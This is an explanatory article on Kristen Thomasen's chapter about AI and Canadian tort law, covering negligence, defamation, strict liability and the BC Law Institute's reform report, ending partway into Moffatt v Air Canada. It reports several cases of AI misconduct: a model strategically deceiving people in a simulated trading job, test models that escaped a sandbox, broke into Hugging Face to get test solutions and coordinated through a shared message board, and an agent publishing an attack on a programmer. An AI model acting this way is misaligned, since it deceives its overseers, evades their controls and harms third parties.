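# Kristen Thomasen on AI and tort law in Canada

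## The chapter, its author and the law it examines

Kristen Thomasen's *AI and Tort Law* (2021) is a book chapter about how people can recover their losses under Canadian law when an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms them. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. It lets the person who suffered a loss (the plaintiff) sue the person or company responsible for it (the defendant), usually for money. Thomasen's central claim is that most people harmed by someone else's AI system will probably have to sue in negligence, the tort of causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care, and that they will find it hard to do so. Some may not sue at all because they cannot work out who the defendant should be.

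The chapter is the fourth of sixteen in Florian Martin-Bariteau and Teresa Scassa's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, which LexisNexis Canada published in 2021. Other chapters cover copyright, competition, health and administrative law, among other fields. Each chapter opens with the key challenges and closes with the risks, the opportunities and the gaps in the law. Martin-Bariteau and Scassa observed that Canada had seen relatively little litigation or legislation specific to AI. A tort scholar writing then therefore had to reason largely from rules that judges had made for other kinds of accident.

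### Thomasen's route to tort law

Thomasen came to the subject through robotics. As a law student at the University of Ottawa, she was a research assistant to Ian Kerr, a professor who studied robotics and automation long before the current interest in them. She later clerked for Justice Rosalie Abella at the Supreme Court of Canada, then returned to Ottawa for a doctorate on privacy in public places. According to the University of Ottawa's profile *Kristen Thomasen*, her thesis criticised the structure of Canada's privacy torts and called for reform, partly because automation makes it easier for people to watch one another. She had therefore already examined gaps in tort law when she wrote the AI chapter.

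Thomasen taught at the University of Windsor from 2017 to 2020 and at the University of British Columbia from 2021 to 2024. In 2024 she returned to Windsor's law faculty as Associate Professor and Chair in Law, Robotics, and Society, the post listed in the University of Windsor's *Kristen Thomasen, Associate Professor*. She was still there in 2026. That year, Meikle (2026) reported in *New publication highlights Windsor Law role in global AI and robotics policy work* on a journal issue that grew out of We Robot, a robotics and AI law conference Thomasen had chaired at Windsor in 2025.

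Much of Thomasen's writing is about how robots affect public space. In *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (2020), she argued that laws about robots often also affect who gets to use a street or a park. She thinks lawmakers should never put a robot's entry into a public space ahead of people's shared use of it, and that where a robot opens a space up, they should avoid letting only some people benefit. She gave an example on the Ottawa Law Review's podcast, *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (2024). During the pipeline protests at Standing Rock, North Dakota, a citizen journalist's drone filmed police using water cannons on protesters on a freezing night. The American aviation regulator restricted drone flights there in a way that kept the airspace open to police but closed it to protesters and citizen journalists.

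### What tort law does for strangers

Tort law matters most where the two sides had no dealings before the accident. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has a contract with the seller that typically sets out who bears which risk, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no such contract. Thomasen says tort law is especially relevant to AI because the system's operator may be a person, a company or a government agent with whom the injured person had no legal relationship.

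In the Ottawa Law Review interview, Thomasen said there ought to be "a tort law type answer", at least in part, when a robot hurts someone in a public place. She would also count exclusion from the space as a kind of harm. The cases she had followed were mostly American. One person injured by a sidewalk robot struggled to get even a reply from the company, let alone compensation. Where test vehicles had injured or killed pedestrians, the companies often settled, which left no ruling for later plaintiffs to rely on. Her larger complaint was that pedestrians and other drivers bear the risk of these road tests without any meaningful chance to consent, while the company benefits by improving its car.

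The machine itself cannot pay anybody. Software owns no assets and is not a person in law, so a court cannot order it to pay damages, as the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) explains. Some human being or corporation has to be liable, and with few exceptions that depends on fault. In an intentional tort, such as battery or trespass, the defendant meant the act or its consequences. In negligence the fault is a lack of reasonable care, and the plaintiff has to prove four things on the balance of probabilities, that is, as more likely than not:

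1. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people.
2. The defendant fell short of the standard of care, the level of care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
3. The plaintiff suffered damage.
4. The defendant's breach caused that damage.

Courts normally decide causation with the but-for test, under which a breach caused the harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, meaning a real risk that a reasonable person would have had in mind. Foreseeability helps courts determine who owes a duty to whom, what the duty requires and how far liability extends.

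Strict liability removes the question of fault. The plaintiff proves damage and causation, and the defendant cannot escape by showing that it was careful.

These rules belong to the common law, which judges develop case by case and which applies in every province and territory except Quebec, a civil law jurisdiction. According to the British Columbia Law Institute, Quebec's rules on defective products differ significantly from those elsewhere: fault is still an important element, but plaintiffs may be able to overcome difficulties of proof by relying on statutory warranties and presumptions. What follows concerns the common law provinces unless Quebec is mentioned.

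### Three kinds of claim, in order of likely use

Thomasen examines three areas of tort law and estimates how large a role each will play. Intentional torts apply when someone uses an AI system to carry out harmful conduct on purpose. She does not expect them to account for most of the litigation, but she thinks they can provide remedies for harms that other areas of law might not cover. They also pose less legal difficulty. Blue (2024), in *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, gives the example of someone who uses AI to fake photographs with another person's image, where the AI is only the wrongdoer's tool and the usual rules still work.

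Thomasen expects strict liability and negligence claims to be more common. A strict liability claim might be more straightforward because the plaintiff has less to prove, but Canadian law allows it only in specific situations. That leaves most plaintiffs with negligence, which requires them to show what a careful defendant would have done differently.

The British Columbia Law Institute made the same forecast three years later, reasoning that negligence will probably predominate in cases about AI because it already does in Canadian tort litigation. The Institute qualified this by noting that several people had by then complained of defamation after chatbots produced false statements about them. ChatGPT said that one of them, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed other people's misconduct. Defamation does not require an intention to harm, so it may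 take up more of the courts' time than the forecast suggests, although a few widely reported complaints are weak evidence of what most plaintiffs will do.

### Autonomy, opacity and emergence

Much of the difficulty in applying these rules comes from three properties of AI systems. The first is autonomy, the ability to pursue an assigned objective without continuous human direction, which systems have to varying degrees. In 2018 an autonomous test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle, on a route that the developer's vehicles had completed safely 50,000 times. The driving system alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and recognised a moving bicycle only when it was too late to avoid her. No human made those classifications, but a test driver was in the car, looking at her phone, so there was still a person whose care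 a court might question.

Opacity is the difficulty of explaining how a system got from its input to its output. Deep Patient, a system for predicting disease, learned from the records of 704,587 patients at one hospital. When its designers tested it on new patients, it was extremely accurate for certain diseases, and they do not know why. They can explain the algorithms it runs on, but they cannot trace every step from one patient's records to a prediction. A patient would want that explanation if a wrong prediction had led to the wrong treatment.

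Emergence is behaviour that a system's makers neither programmed nor predicted. When a navigation system kept steering a helium balloon off course in zigzags on a flight from Puerto Rico to Peru, Google researchers thought the system had failed. It had learned to tack, as sailors do when they head into the wind. Ryan Calo, the American law professor who brought the term into this debate, called emergence "unpredictably useful behaviour" and warned that it could also do harm. Thomasen draws on his account in *Safety in Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Governance in Canada* (2023) to argue that the complexity that makes a tool good at its task can also generate behaviour nobody intended, and that people may not notice it at first.

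Some harmful automated decisions do not involve emergence. Australia's "Robodebt" system wrongly notified about 433,000 people that they had been overpaid. The British Columbia Law Institute concluded that the error was probably not emergent, because someone appears to have programmed the system to average people's incomes in a way that had no legal basis. A court can examine such a human decision with familiar legal methods. Cases are harder when the harmful step came from patterns the system found in data.

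Lawyers disagree about how hard those cases are. In a 2020 article that the British Columbia Law Institute quotes, the Canadian writers Thomas O'Leary and Taylor Armfield thought that a machine learning system might be beyond the effective control of its designers, makers and users, so that current concepts of fault and causation would not fit. The Institute acknowledged that some readers may find this overstated. Thomasen wrote more mildly in 2023 that frameworks such as negligence law are "not always easily applied to automated systems", and cited her own chapter in support. The two positions lead to different reforms. Courts can adjust negligence law if it fits badly only in some cases, but if the concept of fault itself does not fit, better evidence will not help the plaintiff.

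### From the chapter to law reform

Thomasen returned to the theme in February 2022, in a public discussion with Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, then a postdoctoral fellow on AI and regulation at the University of Ottawa. The announced subject was whether Canadian and American tort law can provide justice and compensation when algorithms injure people, and what each country might learn from the other (University of Ottawa, *I'm Not Responsible, I'm Just an Algorithm*, 2022). The organisers described tort law as ostensibly flexible enough to accommodate technical change. They also mentioned vindication, which injured people sometimes want as much as money. A payment from an insurer or public fund could replace lost wages without establishing that anyone had done wrong.

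The 2023 article in the Canadian Bar Review is about government policy more than compensation. Thomasen argues that Canadian lawmakers appeal to "safety" without saying what they mean by it. She draws on abolitionist writers, who want to end policing and prisons and so have had to think about what else keeps people safe. She wants regulators to say whether a rule has a narrow aim, such as preventing collisions, or a broader one, such as helping a community respond to harm. She also wants state agencies to stop invoking public safety to justify technology that makes people less safe. Negligence law is part of this argument because it is one of the existing means of keeping new technology safe. If it fits automated systems poorly, individual plaintiffs may go uncompensated, and companies that expect to lose few lawsuits will have less reason to be careful.

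By the time that article appeared, she was also working on proposals to change the law. The British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body in Vancouver, formed a committee in November 2021 to help it decide how tort law should adapt to harm from autonomous AI systems. British Columbia's Ministry of Attorney General funded the project and sent an observer. Robert Howell, a law professor at the University of Victoria, chaired the committee. Its members included Thomasen, the practising lawyers Maya Medeiros and Cynthia Khoo, the roboticist Cindy Grimm and the cardiologist Teresa Tsang.

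The committee spent more than a year on research and deliberation before the Institute published a consultation paper with tentative recommendations in July 2023. The Institute then extended the deadline for replies to November. The British Columbia branch of the Canadian Bar Association (CBABC) backed negligence as the framework but asked courts to consider the imbalance of power that plaintiffs face (CBABC, *AI and Civil Liability*, 2024). Most respondents favoured strict liability, at least for high-risk systems, but the committee considered their arguments and still recommended against it. The committee did accept some advice. When a legal organisation pointed out that one AI system might supervise another, the committee worded a recommendation so that the people in charge would stay liable.

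The final report, dated April 2024 and released by the Institute that May, contains nine recommendations. Blue, the Institute lawyer who managed the project, wrote that the members had rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new law of torts and had chosen to adapt the existing one. That is compatible with Thomasen's chapter, in which she also expects plaintiffs to rely mainly on negligence. But her expectation is about which claims people will bring, not which claims the law should allow, and the report presents its conclusions as those of the whole committee. The members disagreed on at least one question, which was whether the law should limit contract terms that let developers and operators disclaim liability. The committee made no recommendation on it and did not say who had taken which side. Thomasen's membership alone therefore does not show that she shared the committee's views,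 including its rejection of strict liability.

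## Torts other than negligence: intentional wrongs, discrimination and strict liability

### AI as the tool of a deliberate wrong

A person who deliberately sends a drone into a neighbour commits battery, which is intentional bodily contact without consent, even if an AI system flies the drone. The plaintiff has to prove the contact and the defendant's part in it, but not how the system worked. According to the British Columbia Law Institute, proof of the act is usually enough to imply fault in battery, trespass and similar torts. Intention does not require malice, because tort law treats people as intending whatever is substantially certain to follow from their voluntary acts. If a company sent a robot through a packed crowd knowing that it was bound to hit someone, it would be no defence that the company only meant to deliver a parcel.

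The Ontario Court of Appeal recognised a tort of "intrusion upon seclusion" in *Jones v Tsige* (2012). The plaintiff must show that the defendant invaded her private affairs intentionally or recklessly, without lawful justification, and that a reasonable person would find the invasion highly offensive. She does not have to prove financial loss. Someone who used face recognition software to track a former partner could therefore be liable even if the partner suffered no damage that negligence law recognises. This supports Thomasen's view that intentional torts can remedy harms that other torts do not. Canadian courts continue to recognise new intentional torts, including online harassment in Ontario, and harassment and the public disclosure of private facts in Alberta.

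A person can also use software to commit trespass to goods, which means interfering with someone's belongings. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) cites a recent English case, *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia*, in which the court found Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately infecting a critic's mobile phones with spyware. The result should be the same if a defendant used an AI system to infect the phones.

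All of these claims require human intent. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides AI risks into three kinds: alignment failures, where the system's goals differ from those people gave it; capabilities failures, where it malfunctions; and misuse. She thinks only misuse falls squarely under intentional torts or negligence. The American writer Yavar Bathaee imagined a share-trading program with a social media account that learns to move the market by timing its posts, true or false. A human trader who did that would be a wrongdoer, but here nobody decided to deceive anyone. Researchers later told a language model in a simulated trading job to make profitable trades, and found that it strategically deceived people without being instructed to. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts handle such cases through negligence, widening the duty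 of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

Even a plaintiff with good evidence of intent may prefer to sue in negligence. The Institute points out that liability insurance typically excludes damage the policyholder inflicted on purpose. A plaintiff who proves intent may therefore win a judgment that the defendant cannot pay. This is a reason to expect few intentional tort claims, however often people misuse AI.

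### Defamation

Defamation is different because the plaintiff does not have to prove intention or even carelessness. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, give the three elements in Canadian law: the words would tend to lower the plaintiff's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, they referred to the plaintiff, and they reached at least one other person. A plaintiff can prove all three with a screenshot and a witness, without knowing why the system produced the words. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue similarly that in American law both defamation and invasion of privacy can avoid the "black box" problem, because liability need not depend on anyone's state of mind. Their argument about privacy does not apply well in Ontario, because intrusion upon seclusion requires intention or recklessness there.

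The harder question is who published the words. Canadian law can also hold anyone who aided, assisted or advised in a publication liable. Reingold and colleagues think a court could apply this to a company that set an AI agent's objectives or failed to install safeguards against false output. They also rely on *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The tribunal did not accept that the chatbot was separate from the airline. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision about a different tort, and the chatbot was giving information on behalf of the company that ran it. One agent recently wrote and published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its suggested changes to some code. A court would have to decide whether the publisher of that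 post was the user who started the agent, the developer, or both.

A simpler case reached a Canadian court but ended without a ruling on whether a search company publishes the text its model generates. In December 2025 the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's AI-generated search summary had falsely identified him as a sex offender. A First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled one of his concerts, CKOM reported, though it later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026. According to 105.9 The Region (2026), he sought $1.5 million and alleged that the summary had invented convictions for offences including sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. He had evidence that a reader believed the summary and that a loss followed, which many defamation plaintiffs lack. But he filed a notice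 ending the suit on July 29, and neither side immediately answered questions from The Canadian Press (2026).

### Biased decisions and the missing tort

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a mortgage to an applicant with an impeccable credit history because too many borrowers in her district have defaulted. The British Columbia Law Institute uses this example to show a gap in Canadian law. The refusal arguably fits the broad definition of discrimination that the Supreme Court of Canada has approved, but the applicant would appear to have no remedy. The equality guarantee in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments, not banks. Human rights statutes bind private companies, but they cover only listed grounds such as race, sex and disability, which do not include home address.

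She could try to prove that her district was a proxy for her race. Amazon's same-day delivery in the United States, for example, reportedly left out urban areas with many Black residents, apparently because the company factored in distance from its warehouses. But a proxy is hard to prove, and sometimes there is none. When the United Kingdom cancelled school examinations because of the pandemic, an algorithm set grades partly from each school's past results. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 36 per cent of students received a lower grade than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm tended to lower grades in state schools and raise them in private ones, and many students lost university places. The Institute thinks a Canadian student in that position would probably have no human rights claim.

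In *Seneca College v Bhadauria* (1981), the Supreme Court held that there is no common law tort of discrimination and that breaching a human rights statute does not give the victim a right to sue. Cynthia Khoo, a member of the Institute's committee, has argued that the decision concerned intentional discrimination and does not rule out a negligence claim. Lower courts have shown little interest in this approach. The Institute concluded that legislation may be necessary, citing Thomasen's chapter.

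The committee proposed a new form of negligence claim, which either judges or legislatures could create. Under recommendation 8, a defendant would be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to detect and correct biased output if the result was discrimination and actual damage. The discrimination would have to be on a ground already prohibited by law, or not warranted by "reasonable business or industry practice". Under recommendation 9, a court would conclusively presume damage if the defendant intended the result, or knew of the bias and deliberately left it alone. One respondent objected that this presumption was inconsistent with tort law. The committee replied that courts already presume damage in trespass and libel, and that a plaintiff who had lost little might still receive only a nominal sum.

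The committee preferred courts to human rights tribunals partly because courts give the parties more power to obtain evidence from each other before trial. It also expected the typical harm to be economic, such as a refusal of credit, which courts are used to measuring. Both reasons are sensible, but the test of business practice is a weak point. If most lenders price loans by district, the bank in the mortgage example can say that it followed industry practice, and the applicant for whom the committee designed the remedy might still lose. The outcome would depend largely on how strictly judges read "reasonable".

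### *Rylands v Fletcher* and systems that escape

Defective products are not among the few situations in which Canadian plaintiffs can rely on strict liability, because outside Quebec product liability is a branch of negligence. The best-known situation comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through old shafts whose connection to the mine nobody had known about. The mill owner had to pay anyway. To use the rule today, a plaintiff must prove that:

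1. The defendant put land to a "non-natural" use.
2. For that use, the defendant brought onto the land something likely to do mischief if it escaped.
3. It did escape.
4. The damage was a natural consequence of the escape.

Canadian courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Smith v Inco* (2011), homeowners in Port Colborne, Ontario, sued over nickel that a refinery had deposited in their soil for decades. The Ontario Court of Appeal refused to treat the refinery as a non-natural use of land and rejected the idea that the rule covers every unusually hazardous activity. Most AI accidents fall outside the rule because nothing escapes. A delivery robot that knocks someone down on the pavement, for example, has not escaped, since its operator sent it there.

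In July 2026, however, AI models that OpenAI was testing did get out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited an unknown flaw in the software that isolated the sandbox, worked out that the solutions to their test problems were probably at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into its systems to get them. About 1,200 agents used a message board that they had set up themselves. The UK Human Rights Blog considers what would happen if both companies were English. An AI agent that can conspire with others fits the 1866 judgment's description of something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". But English courts have since confined *Rylands* to isolated escapes from land, and they require the defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm, though not how it would happen.

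According to the blog, English judges are unlikely to create a broader form of strict liability, because negligence can deal with most such incidents. OpenAI might escape liability for the first break-in if it could not reasonably have known of the flaw, but would find that much harder the second time because the models' abilities are now widely known. Trespass to goods might cover some incidents that negligence does not, but no English case has yet applied it to an intrusion that nobody intended. A Canadian plaintiff would probably do no better under *Rylands*. A court that did not treat a nickel refinery as a non-natural use of land is unlikely to treat a data centre as one, and code crossing a network is not closely analogous to water escaping onto neighbouring land.

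### Vicarious liability and the machine as agent

Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' torts even when they have done nothing wrong themselves. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, gives the three elements: a tort, committed by an employee, in the course of employment. In *Bazley v Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a non-profit organisation liable for an employee's sexual assaults on children in its residential care home. The Court asked whether the enterprise had materially increased the risk of such a wrong. Vicarious liability looks attractive for harm from emergent behaviour because the employer does not need to have foreseen the particular act.

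Software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so there is no tort for which the company could be liable. Huberman would address this by treating an autonomous machine as a "pure legal agent", which could make its deployer liable but would have no rights or duties of its own. A judge would compare the machine's outward behaviour with that of a reasonable person. If the behaviour fell short and occurred in the course of deployment, the deployer would be liable. Human agents must consent to act for someone and owe that person loyalty, but Huberman thinks those rules are needed only because human agents have interests of their own.

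The British Columbia committee was not persuaded. It drew several of its objections from an earlier article, Huberman's *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2020). An employer is not liable when an employee goes off on "a frolic of their own", and the committee could not see how a court would decide whether emergent behaviour was a frolic or part of the job. Without an answer, it thought, the theory would differ little from strict liability. That overstates the similarity, because Huberman would still require the plaintiff to show that the machine had behaved unreasonably.

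The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed holding machines to the same standard as people. A stronger objection came from the committee, which replied that machines make mistakes no person would make. GPT-3, an early language model, reportedly answered "yes" and then "no" when someone asked twice whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Judges who measured such errors against human conduct would find nearly all of them unreasonable, and would end up imposing strict liability without having chosen to. Huberman relies on the same comparison and faces the same problem.

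### Should strict liability go further?

The case for openly choosing strict liability goes back at least to the American law professor David Vladeck, who wrote about driverless cars in 2014. He argued that it is unfair for an innocent victim to bear the loss merely because nobody can explain the accident. The makers profit from the product and can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Strict liability also saves everyone the expense of litigating fault that no one can establish. And he thought a predictable rule would be better for innovation.

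The Canadian writers Bucholz and Yu would apply strict liability more selectively, under a scheme they call "graded agency". They argue that anyone who adopts an AI system for their own benefit should bear its risk, but that the form of liability should depend on how much the user delegates to the system. The user of a fully autonomous car would be strictly liable, while someone who keeps the final decision, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, would only have to take reasonable care. In the British Columbia consultation, most respondents favoured strict liability, and some pointed out that Canada had no comprehensive AI regulation to protect people in the meantime. A leading research institute argued that some uses of AI are inherently dangerous, so strict liability for them would not depart far from existing law.

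Huberman disagrees with that last claim because the law singles out explosives and wild animals for carrying more risk than people ordinarily impose on one another, whereas driverless cars will probably be safer than the drivers they replace. Abbott adds that treating AI as intrinsically dangerous would discourage the development of safer technology. This worry is reasonable. A human driver pays only for careless crashes, but under strict liability the owner of a driverless car would pay for every crash it caused. A driverless car that crashed half as often could still cost more to insure, so people might keep driving themselves.

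The committee accepted most of this in its first recommendation, which was against strict liability. Its own main argument was that firms that have to pay however careful they are will have no reason to keep improving their standards. One organisation replied that firms would still gain by having fewer accidents. The committee conceded that this might be true "to an extent" but thought the chance of avoiding liability altogether was a stronger motive.

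The reply deserves more weight than that. A strictly liable firm saves money whenever preventing an accident costs less than the accident would, even if a court would not have found the firm careless for failing to prevent it. Under negligence, a firm has little financial reason to do more than the standard of care requires, and even less if injured people cannot prove that it fell short. The committee hoped to ease this problem of proof by letting judges infer causation in some cases.

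The committee's argument about insurance was stronger. If insurers withdraw because their customers cannot control the risk, a plaintiff may win easily and collect nothing. Something like this happened in the United States late in the twentieth century, and most American courts now limit strict product liability to manufacturing defects. The committee feared that only the largest technology companies, which can insure themselves, would stay in the market. A ceiling on damages might prevent that, but it would leave the people with the worst injuries without full compensation. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with a limit of two million euros for death or injury and one million for property damage and economic loss.

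Confining strict liability to high-risk systems also requires a definition of high risk, and the committee saw no consensus on one. It called the Parliament's 2020 definition vague but acknowledged that the European Union's AI Act had much more specific criteria. Diaz-Granados (2026), in *AI and Tort Liability*, sorts systems into four zones by their private and public risks and benefits, with a separate liability rule for each. That would be more precise than a single line between high and low risk, but general-purpose models would be hard to place, because the same model may draft letters for one customer and control machinery for another.

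## Negligence and product liability: whom to sue and what care they owed

### Finding a defendant: the Tempe collision

Thomasen warns that deciding whom to sue, a seemingly simple first step, might keep people from a remedy in tort law. After an ordinary car accident, the injured person sues the other driver. But an AI system usually combines software, hardware and data from several companies, and the injured person may not know that most of those companies exist.

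The 2018 collision in Tempe shows how much a plaintiff might have to find out. Until slightly over a second before the test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian, its driving system classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her, while the test driver looked at her phone. Suppose this had happened in a common law province and the pedestrian's family had sued in negligence. (This assumes a province that allows such lawsuits, since some, including British Columbia, compensate most road injuries through no-fault insurance instead. It also leaves aside any special rules for motorists.) The family would have at least five possible defendants.

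| Possible defendant | What the family would need to know |
|---|---|
| Test driver | Whether her job was to watch the road, and whether an attentive driver could have stopped |
| Company running the test | What it told its drivers to do, how it checked on them, and who decided that the car was ready for public roads |
| Vehicle maker | Whether the brakes or sensors were faulty, and whether someone had switched off a safety feature |
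| Software developer | Whether it had tested the system on people walking bicycles, and what the car would do when the classification kept changing |
| Supplier of training data | Whether the data contained enough such pedestrians, and whether the developer had asked for them |

In Tempe the developer ran the tests itself, so one company had two of these roles. The driver is the easiest to sue, because everyone understands what a person behind the wheel should be doing and nobody would have to explain the software. If she was an employee at work, her employer would be vicariously liable for her carelessness. Without a driver in the car, the family would lose that claim and have to rely on facts in the companies' files.

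A plaintiff can normally demand documents only after suing someone. Suing all five would be expensive, and a plaintiff who loses against one defendant usually has to pay part of that defendant's legal costs. Even the right defendant may not have the information the plaintiff needs. When teachers in Houston, Texas, challenged dismissals based on a commercial scoring system, the supplier withheld its algorithms and source code from the school district as well as from the teachers. The supplier eventually gave the teachers' expert very limited access, according to the British Columbia Law Institute.

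### Duty of care

Once the family has chosen a defendant, it must prove the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, damage and causation. Damage is obvious in a fatal collision. Causation is much harder to prove when nobody can explain the software, but it matters only if the defendant owed the woman a duty and breached it.

*Cooper v Hobart* (2001) is the leading Canadian case on when a duty of care exists. An investor who had lost money through a mortgage broker sued the official who licensed brokers in British Columbia, arguing that he should have acted sooner. The Supreme Court of Canada found no duty. It held that a duty requires reasonably foreseeable harm to the plaintiff and "proximity", a relationship in which the defendant's conduct could affect the plaintiff so closely and directly that the defendant ought to have her interests in mind. Even then, a court may refuse to recognize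 a duty for wider policy reasons.

This test is easiest to meet when someone is physically injured on a road. Drivers owe a duty to pedestrians, and a company that sends test cars onto public streets should have pedestrians in mind too. It is less certain that the data supplier owes them a duty. If it sold the same street photographs to mapmakers, advertisers and carmakers, it could argue that its link to one pedestrian in one city was too remote to establish proximity.

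### Standard of care

Judges decide how much care was reasonable by looking at expert evidence, trade custom, earlier decisions and legislation, none of which is decisive. In *Ryan v Victoria* (1999), the Supreme Court held that neither breaking nor obeying a safety statute automatically determines whether a defendant is liable.

Canadian courts have had little of this material for AI. Parliament had not yet decided on the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act when the Institute reported in April 2024, and the bill died in January 2025. The federal government did announce a voluntary code for advanced generative systems in September 2023. Companies that adopted it, including Telus, IBM and Cohere, promised measures such as testing their systems with simulated attacks and having people monitor them. A court could treat these promises as evidence of what careful developers do, even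 in a case against a company that never adopted the code.

The British Columbia committee declined to define the standard of care because international practice was still changing. Instead, it listed precautions that recur in policy documents from several countries. Developers should have someone independent validate a system, build in logs and keep monitoring it after release. Operators should follow the developer's instructions, train their staff and keep records.

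In the Tempe example, the developer could point to its vehicles' long record of safe trips on the same route. That record is good evidence that the system could handle the road, but weaker evidence that it could handle people pushing bicycles, who may seldom have crossed in front of it. The family would probably do better to ask how the company made sure its test drivers were watching, because a judge can assess poor supervision without knowing anything about neural networks.

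### Defective products

The family could also sue in product liability. Canadian courts outside Quebec recognise three kinds of claim:

- **Negligent manufacture:** one item differs from its design in a dangerous way, such as a car with a badly soldered sensor.
- **Negligent design:** the design itself is dangerous, as it might be if a driving system could recognise a person or a bicycle but not the two together.
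- **Failure to warn:** a company does not give adequate warning of a hazard that it knew about at release or discovered later.

All three require fault. Under the leading case, the Ontario appeal *Phillips v Ford* (1971), the plaintiff must prove that at least one defendant involved in designing, manufacturing or distributing the product failed to take reasonable care. A few provinces, including Saskatchewan and New Brunswick, add statutory warranties that bind the makers of consumer products.

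The difference between American and Canadian product liability law matters less for AI than for products with manufacturing defects, such as bottles that explode. American law is more generous to plaintiffs in those cases because most states impose strict liability for manufacturing defects. But copies of a program are normally identical, so a dangerous flaw in software will usually be a design defect. For design defects, American courts ask either whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost or whether the product was more dangerous than a consumer would expect. Both tests resemble negligence, so an American plaintiff would have to argue about alternative designs much as a Canadian would.

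Lawyers also disagree about whether AI software is a product, a service or both. A Manitoba court held in 1973 that software integrated with hardware came under the province's sale of goods statute. That ruling helps with the software in a car but not with a program that people use over the internet. The European Union's new directive on defective products includes software in its definition of "product". The British Columbia committee thought that Canadian courts could avoid the question by applying the manufacturer's duty of care by analogy.

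### Developers as manufacturers, operators as ordinary defendants

The committee divided defendants into upstream defendants, who design, develop, train and test a system before release, and downstream defendants, who use it or control its risks afterwards. A company that builds a system for its own use, like the developer in Tempe, belongs to both groups.

Recommendation 2 would treat developers like the makers of complex products. The developer of a complete system would owe a duty of care to anyone a dangerous defect could foreseeably affect, and component developers would owe a similar duty for their own parts. Courts already presume proximity between manufacturers and the people their products may injure, so plaintiffs would not have to prove it in each case. A manufacturer's duty also covers the whole product, including parts it bought from others.

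The Tempe family could therefore sue the developer without first working out whether the fault lay in a camera, the classification software or the training data. If the developer blamed a supplier, it would almost certainly bring that supplier into the lawsuit, and it would know the supplier's name even though the family did not. Canadian case law is less settled on whether component makers owe a direct duty to consumers, but in *Burr v Tecumseh Products* (2023) the Ontario Court of Appeal disapproved of a trial judge's remark that they do not.

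This works best for something like a car, which one company sells as a unit under its own name. It works less well for a tool that a small firm assembles from an open-source model and rented services. The firm may have no money to pay damages, and the model's developer may never have heard of the tool.

Recommendations 3 and 4 deal with the downstream side. An operator is a person or company with managerial authority over how the system runs, and therefore with some control over the risk. It need not own the system or profit from it. A technician who only follows orders is not an operator, and neither, probably, was the Tempe test driver, although she would still have owed pedestrians the ordinary duty of a person in charge of a car. Operators, and others who provide services in connection with a system's operation, would be liable under the general law of negligence. The UK Jurisdiction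 Taskforce, a group of English legal experts, likewise sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI and thinks that a careless user would probably be liable for foreseeable harm, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

Control is a sensible basis for liability, because the company that decides where and when a robot runs can also stop it. But a bystander cannot see who has managerial authority. A judge could use the committee's three recommendations to decide which defendants owe a duty once they are in court, but the recommendations do not require anyone to put a name and telephone number on a delivery robot. Those contact details might have done more for the injured person in Thomasen's example, who struggled to get a reply from the company.

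### A human standard for the machine

Ryan Abbott proposes holding machines to the same standard as people, which would spare the plaintiff much of the search through company files. Someone hit by a human driver does not have to prove what the driver was thinking, and Abbott sees no reason to demand more when software was driving. A defendant could still win by showing that a careful human might have done the same. Once systems became safer than people, Abbott would compare them with other systems of the same kind.

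The committee used the Tempe crash to support its objection that such a rule would drift into strict liability. It said a human driver would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian despite the bicycle.

That is probably true, but it doesn't fully answer Abbott's argument. He would ask whether a careful driver would have hit her, not whether one would have mistaken her for something else. If she had stepped out too late for anyone to stop, the defendant would win under his rule no matter how the software had classified her. The committee's objection is stronger where no human does the job. Nobody can predict disease from patterns in hundreds of thousands of patients' records, as Deep Patient did, so a judge would have no careful person to compare it with.

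### *Moffatt v Air Canada*: a chatbot's wrong answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

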